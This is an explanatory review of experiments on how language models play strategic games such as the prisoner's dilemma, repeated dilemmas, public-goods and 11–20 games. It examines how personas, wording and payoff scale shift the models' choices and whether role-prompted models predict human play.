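Swapping the payoffs 2 and 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into snowdrift, and swapping 5 and 10 turns it into the stag hunt. Making both swaps produces prisoner's delight, which has no dilemma. A player who follows only the payoffs should therefore always defect in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperate in prisoner's delight, whatever the setting.

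The settings were a diplomatic summit, a meeting between the heads of two firms, a similar meeting about environmental policy, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a choice between two friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2 answered each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game. It tended to cooperate in the stag hunt and prisoner's delight and defect in the other two games, as if its choice depended only on whether mutual cooperation gave 10 points or 5. With a friend, however, it nearly always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. LLaMa-2 distinguished more finely between the games, but its choices also varied more with the setting. GPT-3.5 usually defected, even in prisoner's delight, where defecting earns fewer points whatever the other player does. When the researchers asked it to explain one such choice, it wrote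 that 2 points were more than 3.

Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-3.5 is highly sensitive to context, while GPT-4's choices depend more on the structure of the game. They base this partly on a dominance analysis, which measures how much each game or setting improves a statistical prediction of the model's choices. The averages below come from the figures in their 2023 table.

| Model | Average importance of a game | Average importance of a setting |
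|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The settings mattered more than the games for GPT-3.5, but neither explained much of its behavior. In absolute terms, the average setting was about six times as important for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5. Most of GPT-4's sensitivity to setting came from friendship, which scored 0.161. The other four settings each scored 0.032 or less. A model's choices can therefore depend strongly on payoffs in general but not in one particular relationship.

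The friendship prompt doesn't isolate the effect of identity either, because it also changes the player's goal. It asks the model to choose what is best for the friendship and its own values, "measured by a subjective score in points", while the business prompt asks for the largest profit, also in points. If the points already measure the good of the friendship, a model that takes the prompt literally should still defect for 10 points, but GPT-4 seems to have given the word "friendship" more weight than the number. It explained that a one-time choice shows how much trust there is between friends, so it treated the lack of a future round as a reason to cooperate.

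*Framing the Game* (2025) cites experiments in which people, too, chose differently in the prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it was described as cooperative or competitive. In one well-known example, researchers called the same game either a Wall Street game or a community game. A model that responds to the setting isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Lorè and Heydari write in the journal version of their study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), that departures from equilibrium shouldn't count as irrationality. In the 2023 version, they concluded overall that their results suggested language models were "unfit for strategic interaction", but in 2024 they wrote that such models could effectively aid or even replace human decision-makers.

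The models in this experiment are now old. The prompt told them to think step by step, but they could not write out any reasoning because it also told them to answer with a single letter.

### Larger and newer models

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine larger models in two-player games with several rounds. In one game, the model plays John, the head of a company developing a language model, and must decide whether to train it on data that violates users' privacy. If both companies respect privacy, they split the market evenly. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of the users. If both do, the scandal cuts the number of new users to 60, or 30 each. Assuming a normal month brings 100 new users, violating privacy is the dominant strategy, because it earns 75 users instead of 50 against a rival who respects privacy and 30 instead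 of 25 against one who doesn't.

The other moral settings involved a contract to report earnings truthfully and a choice between a harmful and a safe cleaning product. Backmann and colleagues compared every moral setting with a neutral version of the game. They didn't give the models an explicit goal in either version, which avoids the main flaw of the environmental policy game.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral settings |
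|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings than in the neutral version, by 8 to 48 percentage points, and this lowered their payoffs. GPT-4o's average payoff fell from 80% to 32% on a scale from the worst to the best payoff available in each round. In some games, a player whose payoff fell too low was eliminated. GPT-4o stayed above the threshold in every risky round of the neutral version, but in only 54% of them in the moral settings.

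This is stronger evidence than the policy game that wording can outweigh payoffs, but the wording that mattered was probably the description of the actions rather than the role. If anything, the role of company head favours profit. The moral settings differ from the neutral version mainly in what the actions mean, such as violating privacy or breaking a contract. The word "pollute" could have had a similar effect in the policy game, so part of the preference for green choices there may come from the action rather than the assigned identity.

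In both experiments, the Qwen models seemed the most likely to abandon the cooperative action when the description was neutral, although they belong to different generations. A developer's training may therefore influence how much a description affects a model's choices, just as it influences how the model plays without one.

The largest test with recent models, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), points to the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 turned the risks in a public database into 1,535 first-person stories, 490 of which are prisoner's dilemmas. In one, the player is a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The stories describe the payoffs in words, such as "by far my worst case".

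Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o in 79%, GPT-5.2 in 59%, Gemini 3 Pro in 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. All five played the same roles in the same situations, so the role alone evidently doesn't determine the choice. A defence minister's duty to protect the country, for example, could justify either action, so each model has to interpret what the role requires.

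Cobben and colleagues also varied how they presented the payoffs. Adding explicit numbers to the stories raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 points. When the models saw only the numbers, with no story, they chose equilibrium actions 91% of the time on average, a baseline that Llama and Mistral couldn't provide in the policy game. These models can usually find the equilibrium, but many of them don't choose it when the same game is told as a story with people and consequences. However, removing the story also removes the role, the stakes and the moral language together, so the difference can't be attributed to identity.

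Even small models can now provide such a baseline. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or leave it for the other. A player who follows the payoffs and reasons backwards from the last turn takes the money immediately. With no persona, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4-Nano took it almost every time at most decision points. Rerunning the policy game on models like these would at least show whether a persona changes the choices of a player that otherwise follows its payoffs.

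### How far the claim holds

There is good evidence, from several experiments and dozens of models, that a description of who is playing and what the actions mean can lead a model to give up a large part of its stated payoff. How much it gives up depends heavily on the model. The environmental policy game does not justify the stronger conclusion that identity overrides incentives. Only two of the four models, both from one developer, chose differently enough without a persona to suggest that anything had been overridden, and their neutral prompt also told them to find an equilibrium. Visible payoffs also seem to have changed what the models with personas did.

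Identity probably accounts for less of this than the policy game suggests. When Wang and colleagues assigned players only an identity, such as a gender or an occupation, contributions to a public good rarely changed. The Activist also has a cause that bears directly on the decision and a prompt that explains the downside of staying silent.

A cleaner experiment would use a single activist and keep the instructions the same in every condition, adding or removing only the identity. The researcher would then raise the payoff for staying silent and record where the model stops campaigning. A model that stops at 20 points is trading the role off against the payoff. The identity overrides the incentives only if the model keeps campaigning however high that payoff goes and would have stayed silent without the identity.

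## Do assigned roles hold up in repeated games?

In a repeated game, unlike a one-shot game, the model has to keep to its role over many rounds, while a partner rewards or betrays it and the last round approaches. The move that fits the role is also less obvious. A generous player may refuse to be exploited forever, and a selfish one will often cooperate because it gains more over time if its partner cooperates in return. Researchers therefore also need to know how the partner behaves to judge whether a role has held up.

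### Fifteen prompts and four fixed partners

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) reports an early test on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Phelps and Russell wrote three personas for each of four dispositions: altruistic (such as "a selfless philanthropist"), cooperative (a diplomatic negotiator), competitive ("a ruthless equities trader") and selfish ("a cunning strategist"). The three control prompts were a blank prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a participant in a psychology experiment". The researchers combined each of the 15 prompts with 30 random variations in details such as capital letters and the order and labels of the options, so that no single wording could drive the results.

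Each simulated player played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the dilemma, both players earned $5 if they both cooperated and $3 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other earned nothing. The partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, copying the player's previous move. One version of tit-for-tat opened by cooperating and the other by defecting.

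| Persona group | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the repeated dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The groups rank in the same sensible order in both games, but in the repeated game even the selfish and competitive personas cooperated in more than a third of rounds. Phelps and Russell had predicted that selfish players would cooperate as little as possible with every partner, and they counted this prediction as rejected. But a selfish player wouldn't necessarily behave that way. The table below shows what a purely selfish player would do if they knew the partner's rule.

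| Partner | Best plan | Total earned | Rounds of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect | $42 | 0 of 6 |
| Always defects | Always defect | $18 | 0 of 6 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | Cooperate until the last round | $32 | 5 of 6 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | Cooperate until the last round | $27 | 5 of 6 |

This player cooperates 42% of the time on average across the four partners, close to the selfish group's 41%. The match is probably a coincidence, because GPT-3.5 spread its cooperation across the partners quite differently. GPT-3.5 did not cooperate detectably more with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting than with the partner that always defected in any of the 15 combinations of persona group and model version.

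These two partners should be easy to tell apart, because the first always cooperates in the round after a cooperative move and the second never cooperates. Even a player using plain tit-for-tat would cooperate in three of the six rounds with the first and only one with the second. GPT-3.5 responded to friendly partners, and most groups cooperated more with partners that opened by cooperating. But it didn't adapt to a hostile partner that would have cooperated in return.

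There are some hints that the model responded to payoffs. Under the selfish personas, the June 2023 version cooperated more with the friendlier tit-for-tat partner than with the partner that always cooperated, which makes sense for a selfish player because only the tit-for-tat partner punishes defection. How the model followed its roles also changed between versions. With altruistic personas, the two earlier versions cooperated less with partners that opened by defecting, while the November version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. Whether the November version played the role better depends on whether an altruist should keep cooperating with someone who exploits them.

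The prompt also instructed the model both to earn as much money as possible and to make decisions consistent with its role. These instructions conflict for the philanthropist, so the modest gap between the altruistic and control groups may understate the effect of the role alone.

### Characters with a life story

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues used richer roles in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026). They wrote 20 Portuguese characters, including a psychology student who forgives easily and a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. Four small open models played the characters at two temperature settings, for a total of 160 games of 15 rounds each. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which had instructions about how to talk but none about how to play. In each round, the two models exchanged remarks in Portuguese, and then each chose to split or steal. Each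 got 3 points if both split and 1 if both stole. If only one stole, it got 5 points and the other got none.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most reliably, and the self-interested ones stole more often. The group that Leon and colleagues call analytical had the highest rate of exploitation, but it contains only two characters, a detached young woman and a gambler. Each character played eight games, so the result may reflect these two descriptions more than analytical people in general.

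The model mattered at least as much as the character. Phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most of their games, so the life story could make little difference. The two Gemma models varied more. Ministral also often ended its remark by announcing its decision, so its partner could react before choosing.

Splitting can be consistent with a selfish role here, since fifteen rounds of mutual splitting earn 45 points, while stealing every time from a tit-for-tat partner earns only 19. Because Leon and colleagues didn't fix the partner's strategy, a salesman who keeps splitting may have dropped his role or may be splitting to keep his partner cooperating and earn more points. They recognise the problem and suggest that future studies use a small set of fixed partner strategies, as Phelps and Russell did.

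Models also have their own tendencies in repeated games. Leon and colleagues cite Akata and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 did well in repeated games that reward self-interest but less well in those that require coordination. They also cite Willis and colleagues (2025), who compared aggressive, cooperative and neutral dispositions in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the choice of model affected which dispositions succeeded.

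### The same game in different units

The largest test of personas in repeated games, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), also varied the scale of the payoffs, which should have made no difference. It used a prisoner's dilemma set in a criminal interrogation. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better, and each cell lists the player's own penalty first.

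| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Player plays B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A is defection. It lowers a player's penalty from 10 to 6 if the other player chooses A, and from 2 to 0 if the other chooses B. But both players are better off if they both choose B, the cooperative option, than if they both choose A.

Han and colleagues then multiplied every penalty by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. At the smallest scale, the penalties are 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and at the largest they are 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000. Game theory predicts that this should not affect players' choices, because the options keep the same ranking.

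| Scale | Expected penalty from A | Expected penalty from B |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| × 1 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| × 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |

Option A is better in every row, by the same ratio. Multiplying the penalties by 1,000 also doesn't change the choices of players with social preferences. If the other player chooses B, a player who wants the lowest combined penalty compares 4 for B with 10 for A, or 4,000 with 10,000, and prefers B in both cases. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because the penalties in all ten rounds grow by the same factor.

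The prediction assumes that the player cares only about the penalties, as Han and colleagues point out. Suppose a player also dislikes betraying a partner as much as receiving a penalty of 3, whatever the scale. At the original scale, betraying a cooperative partner reduces the player's penalty by only 2, so the player stays loyal. When the penalties are multiplied by 1,000, betrayal reduces it by 2,000, so the player defects. A fixed dislike of betrayal would therefore make cooperation fall as the penalties grow.

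The experiment tested five commercial models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, and the prompt announced the number of rounds. A single sentence assigned each player a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and players were never told each other's persona. Each model played ten repetitions of every combination of ten scales, five languages and four persona pairings, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The experiment had no condition without a persona.

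| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (× 0.25) | 45.2% (× 1) | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (× 100) | 49.4% (× 0.1) | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (× 1,000) | 87.2% (× 0.25) | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (× 0.01) | 68.0% (× 5) | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (× 0.01) | 91.0% (× 2) | 63.6 |

All five ranges are larger than chance would explain, though a range always includes some noise. The error margins suggest that chance alone would give Claude a range of about five points, so its actual range of 8.1 points is a small effect. Grok's range of 63.6 points is very large. In the first round it was 76 points, and the partner's behaviour can't have caused that because the model's only input was the prompt.

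Grok's choices don't look like a response to higher stakes, which should mostly push cooperation in one direction. It cooperated 82% of the time at a payoff scale of 0.25, 63% at 0.5 and 81% at 1. Its rate also fell from 88% at 10 to 65% at 100, then rose to 87% at 1,000. In six of the ten pairs of models, cooperation rates tended to move in opposite directions as the scale changed. The five-model average therefore varied by only 15.4 points and was a poor summary of any one model.

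The language of the prompt also made a large difference. In English, Grok cooperated 14% of the time at the smallest scale and 100% at a scale of 10. At the smallest scale, Claude cooperated 65% of the time in French and 17% in Vietnamese. These aren't pure effects of language, because Han and colleagues kept some faults in the prompts they took from an earlier study. The Chinese and Arabic versions call the numbers penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward.

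### When "selfish" means more cooperation

The table shows the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model cooperated more with the selfish persona.

| Model | No number above 1 (× 0.01 and × 0.1) | Larger numbers (× 0.25 to × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
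| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Claude and Gemini followed the personas at the larger scales, but at the two smallest they cooperated less when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish. Claude's difference in cooperation between the two personas changed abruptly, from −23 points at a scale of 0.1 to +21 at 0.25, although the penalties were only two and a half times as large. Qwen and Grok reversed the personas at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish.

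A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the personas at every scale, by 55 to 71 points. Han and colleagues report it only in an appendix because it was a preview version that others may be unable to retest. Its results show that the prompt doesn't always cause a reversal, and that even two models from the same company can respond in opposite ways.

Qwen's and Grok's reversals may come from the police interrogation story, in which a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who helps the police, here by betraying the other suspect. Han and colleagues consider this ambiguity the most likely explanation, but they didn't test it and make no claim about the cause. It could explain why Qwen almost always defected when told it was cooperative. It explains Qwen's behavior with the selfish persona less well. A selfish suspect also has good reason to betray the other, yet Qwen usually chose the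 option with the higher penalty for itself.

Another possible explanation for both halves is that the model treats the numbers as points to collect instead of penalties to avoid. The table would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped. Option B would earn more points whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), while both players would do better if both chose A (6 each instead of 2). A selfish player would choose B and a cooperative one would choose A, which is the pattern Qwen mostly followed, and the experiment would record the selfish player as cooperating.

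The contradictory goal in the Chinese and Arabic prompts makes this mistake more likely, although the goal in the English prompt is clearly for players to minimise their penalties. The models also had little chance to correct it, because they wrote only about two tokens per decision. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the table, but they note that this doesn't show whether the models understood the dilemma.

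Changing the prompt could separate these explanations. If the word "cooperative" causes the reversal, replacing the interrogation with a business partnership, or the persona with "You are loyal to your partner", should remove it. If the sign of the numbers causes it, keeping the story but stating the outcomes as gains should remove it.

The result shows how much a short description leaves open to interpretation. Horton and colleagues' personas, such as "You only care about your own payoff", specify how to compare outcomes, and models followed them almost perfectly in one-shot games. With "You are selfish", the model has to work out which outcomes are good and which option a selfish person would choose. The experiment also had no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether the selfish persona raised cooperation or the cooperative one lowered it.

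### Four explanations for the effect of scale

Han and colleagues offer four explanations for why the scale matters, and more than one could be right.

The story, the persona and the stated goal stay the same as the payoffs grow, so models may give the text more weight when the payoffs are small. This fits the finding that persona effects depend on the scale. But giving the persona more weight should strengthen its effect, and in Claude and Gemini the effect changed direction. The interrogation story may help explain this. When the payoffs are tiny, a model might take "cooperative" in its everyday sense, as describing a suspect who helps the police, while larger payoffs might lead it to focus on the payoffs again. Removing the story or the persona would test this.

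The second explanation is that models represent small decimals differently from whole numbers. Penalties below 1 are rare in ordinary text, and models split them into different tokens. Consistent with this, much of the change occurs at or below the original scale. Han and colleagues tested one version of this explanation on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two. Cooperation changed by only about one point, compared with almost ten when the scale went from 0.1 to 1. The number of decimal places is therefore not the cause, though writing the numbers in words or scientific notation might still matter.

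Companies also train their models differently after pre-training, which could explain why Qwen and Grok reversed the personas throughout and the others did not. Comparing a model before and after post-training would test this. But it would mainly show at which stage of training the difference arises, and researchers would still have to find out what the model had learned.

The last possibility is that the models imitate how people respond to stakes. In human experiments, larger stakes usually have modest effects, which tend to go in the same direction within a given game and appear when the money is large relative to people's income. The models' changes were often much larger, went in different directions and were concentrated where the numbers were small. If the models are imitating people, they are doing so inaccurately.

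Han and colleagues also propose a version without numbers, in which the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. This would show how much of the behaviour depends on numerical payoffs. Until someone runs that test, a repeated-game study that uses one set of payoffs may be measuring a response to those particular numbers, and a persona effect found at one scale may disappear or reverse at another.

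### Do the models respond to each other?

Personas could also change how a model responds to its partner, as well as how often it cooperates. Han and colleagues compared each game with four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Most games didn't match any single strategy exactly, and ten rounds are often too few to tell the strategies apart. For example, if both players cooperate throughout, their moves fit every strategy except always defect.

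A simpler approach is to measure how a model's next move depends on the previous round. The first column below shows how much more often a model cooperated after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. The second column shows how much more often it cooperated after cooperating itself than after defecting.

| Model | Effect of partner's last move (points) | Effect of own last move (points) |
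|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19 | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −10 | 75 |

The partner's move had a modest effect in four models. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. In all five, the model's own previous move had a larger effect, and Han and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on their own past actions than on their partner's.

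Combining cooperative and selfish players probably inflates the figures in the second column. If one persona makes a model cooperate nearly all the time and the other makes it defect nearly all the time, a player who has just cooperated probably has the first persona and will cooperate again, even if the model ignores its previous move. Qwen is close to this extreme. If it cooperated at random, 7% of the time with one persona and 80% with the other, the combined data would still show a gap of about 54 points. Much of Qwen's 75-point gap may therefore come from a role that stays the same for ten rounds. If so, the role held up well over time, though its effect was the opposite of what its name suggests.

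### Contributing to a public good for twenty rounds

The repeated public-goods game in *The AI in the Mirror* lasted 20 rounds. In each round, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player. Each model received an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to maximise its own payoff, or a neutral prompt containing only the rules. GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B, with 100 games for every combination of prompts.

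In the first study, when both players had the selfish prompt, falsely telling each that it was playing against itself raised GPT-4o's average contribution by 3.0 points and Sonnet 4's by 3.3. A selfish player might have a good reason to contribute more. If a copy will make the same choice, contributing everything earns each player 16 points a round, while contributing nothing earns 10. A player with the collective prompt has no such reason to contribute less, because each contributed point raises the total whatever the other player does. Yet when both players had the collective prompt, the same false message lowered contributions by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and by 0.4 for Sonnet 4.

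The effect depended on the experimental setup. A second study reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name in every round. The increases with the selfish prompts shrank to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet 4. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 wrote that this was "the SEVENTH reminder" and interpreted the repetition as a growing emphasis on competition. In a third study, which used groups of four real copies, Sonnet 4 with the collective prompt contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing with copies of itself, the opposite of the first result.

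The later rounds show more directly whether the roles lasted. With the collective or neutral prompt in the second study, GPT-4o kept its contributions stable or raised them, no matter how Sonnet 4 played. Llama 4 always defected in the last round, whatever its prompt. This makes sense for a selfish player, who has nothing left to gain from the other player's goodwill. But a player who cares about collective welfare should still contribute everything, because every 10 points contributed still become 16.

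## Do role-prompted models predict how people play?

Predicting how people play is harder than following a persona. A model told to be selfish only has to make the selfish choice, but a simulated population needs about as many selfish players as a real one. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai made an early attempt in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023). They simulated ultimatum games with several GPT models, varying the players' titles and surnames to represent a varied group of people. The larger models usually accepted fair offers and often refused very low ones, as people do, while the smaller ones barely responded to the size of the offer. But when the researchers simulated people estimating facts, some of the most advanced models gave the exact answer nearly every time, whereas real people's errors vary widely.

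### Mixing three personas to match people

No single persona can reproduce the variety in people's choices, but a mixture might. Horton and colleagues used preference personas instead of names. They recorded how often the selfish, fair and total-payoff personas chose Left in each of Charness and Rabin's six dictator games, then searched for the mixture whose choices came closest to people's, measured by squared differences. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish, 10% fair and 37% total-payoff.

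In the Barc2 game, the selfish and fair personas choose Left and the total-payoff persona chooses Right, so

predicted share choosing Left = (0.53 × 1) + (0.10 × 1) + (0.37 × 0) = 0.63.

The share among Charness and Rabin's subjects was 52%, so the prediction is 11 points too high. The same calculation works for four of the other games, assuming that each persona always follows its instruction, as GPT-4o's personas very nearly did. In Berk26 both options total 800, so the instruction doesn't determine the total-payoff persona's choice, and the calculation uses GPT-4o's actual choice, which was always Right. In Berk29 the dictator gets 400 either way, so the selfish persona gives no prediction. The dictator's payoff comes first in each pair.

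| Game | Left | Right | Mixture choosing Left | People choosing Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 63% | 52% |
| Barc8 | 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 53% | 67% |
| Berk15 | 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 53% | 27% |
| Berk23 | 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Berk26 | 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 53% | 78% |

The mixture makes the same prediction for three games in which people behaved very differently. In two of them, Barc8 and Berk15, the dictator can give up 100 points so that the other player gets 400 more. This leaves the dictator with fewer points than the other player in Barc8 but an equal number in Berk15, and people were much more willing to do it in Berk15. The selfish persona refuses in both games and the other two accept in both, so changing the weights can't make the predictions differ. The mixture would need a different kind of persona, such as one who likes to help but hates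 to fall behind.

Horton and colleagues tested the mixtures on games they hadn't used for fitting. In these two-stage games, one player either accepts a fixed division or lets the other player choose between two more. For each of four models, they drew 100 simulated players according to the weights and had each play every game five times in both roles. Averaged across the models, the mean squared error was 0.094 with personas and 0.182 without them. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 31 and 43 percentage points.

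That is a clear improvement, but 31 points is still a large error. If the human shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, predicting 50% for every game would give a mean squared error of only 0.083. Horton and colleagues compare the mixtures only with models without a persona, so it isn't clear that the mixtures would beat a prediction of 50% for every game.

### From one game to 883,320

Manning and Horton (2026) ran a much larger test in *General Social Agents*. They wanted prompts that predict how people play games with no human data, and they worried about overfitting. Suppose people offer between $6 and $9 in a $20 dictator game. A model told to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" will match them perfectly, but that prompt makes no sense if there is only $5 to divide. "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both games. They therefore wrote candidate prompts based on a theory,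 fit a mixture of them to one game, and checked it on related games with different rules before relying on it.

The seed games come from a 2012 study by Arad and Rubinstein. In the basic version, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Requesting 20 is the safe choice. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. Economists call these players level 0, level 1 and level 2. Most of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 subjects chose 17 or 18, but GPT-4o without a persona chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 trials.

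Manning and Horton wrote ten candidate personas, most of which state how many steps ahead the player thinks. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" and 34% to a similar persona that ranges from level 0 to level 5. Most of the rest went to one that picks low numbers at random. The mismatch with people's choices, measured by KL divergence (zero when two distributions are identical), fell from 2.7 to 0.3 in the basic game. In two variants with different payoffs, which they hadn't used for fitting, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

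They also fitted mixtures of personas with no plausible connection to the game. A set of historical figures, in which Julius Caesar got 89% of the weight, and a set of Myers-Briggs personality types both did little better than the model without a persona. A set of players who "always pick" a particular number matched the basic game perfectly but did worse than the model without a persona in both variants. A perfect fit to one game is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will predict another.

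The next test used four new games with ranges of 1–10 or 1–7, played by 955 people recruited online. In every game, the level-based mixture's error was at least 53% lower than that of GPT-4o without a persona. In two of the four, the mixture predicted these people's choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data, which came from another time and place.

For the main experiment, Manning and Horton turned the game into a template with six adjustable parts, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. The template produces 883,320 games. In one, each player chooses a number from 5 to 14 and receives that number of points minus two. Both get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly six. Some games reward coordination, while in others only one player can win the bonus. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and preregistered the experiment,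 including the simulated answers, before collecting any human choices. They recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game.

They then compared how much probability each method had assigned to the numbers people chose. The rivals included GPT-4o without a persona, the Nash equilibrium (with a standard procedure for choosing one when a game had several), and the cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random and the others respond optimally to a mix of players who think fewer steps ahead. The researchers added the cognitive hierarchy model after the preregistration, at readers' suggestion. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

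| Rival prediction | Mixture's probability relative to the rival's | Rival's probability relative to an equal guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 | 1 |

The mixture beat all its rivals on a random sample from a population of games that the model can't have memorised. This is the best evidence so far that personas can help predict people in new situations. But the last column shows that the three main rivals all did worse than a guess that gives every number the same probability, mostly because they put too much weight on a few numbers. The mixture beat that guess by 22%. The number it gave the highest probability matched people's choices 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

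For this comparison, Manning and Horton also assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time, because a method would otherwise get an infinitely bad score if it gave zero probability to something a person did. The cognitive hierarchy model already includes random players. The mixture stayed ahead when they changed the 20% to 5%, 10% or 30%.

All 883,320 games involve picking a number, and the personas describe how far ahead a player thinks, not what the player values. The result therefore doesn't show that a mixture of selfish and fair personas would predict dictator or public-goods games equally well. An appendix applies the method to Charness and Rabin's allocation games and includes its own experiment, but on a much smaller scale.

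### The same game with a different verdict

Gao, Burtch and colleagues studied the same 11–20 game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) and concluded that models are poor substitutes for people. They ran eight models from early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 1,000 times each. None matched the human distribution of choices. All except GPT-3.5 chose mainly 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's answers were more varied than people's.

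Identity personas didn't help. Gao and colleagues collected answers from another 143 Americans and gave the models each person's age, gender, race, education, income, religion and other details, but the simulated answers became neither more varied nor more human. A plausible explanation from Manning and Horton is that someone's age and religion give the model no method for deciding what to request, while a prompt like "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" does.

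Human examples helped a little more, but the models tended to copy them. When the prompt included three high sample answers, the models' answers clustered around those numbers, and the same happened with low ones. GPT-4's answers came closer to people's when it could consult Arad and Rubinstein's paper, but still didn't match them. The only model that did was a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had trained further on the choices and reasons in that paper. They tested it against the same choices, so the result shows that the model could learn the human distribution but doesn't show whether it could predict a new one.

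Some models misunderstood the rules. Two Claude 3 models explained their choices as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel *more* than the other. Claude 3 Opus also justified high numbers as fairer to the other player. Yet in earlier studies, models had reasoned at least as deeply as people in the "beauty contest", a famous game that tests the same skill. Gao and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised that game. When asked to write out the instructions, the models got them right 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest, but almost never for the 11–20 game.

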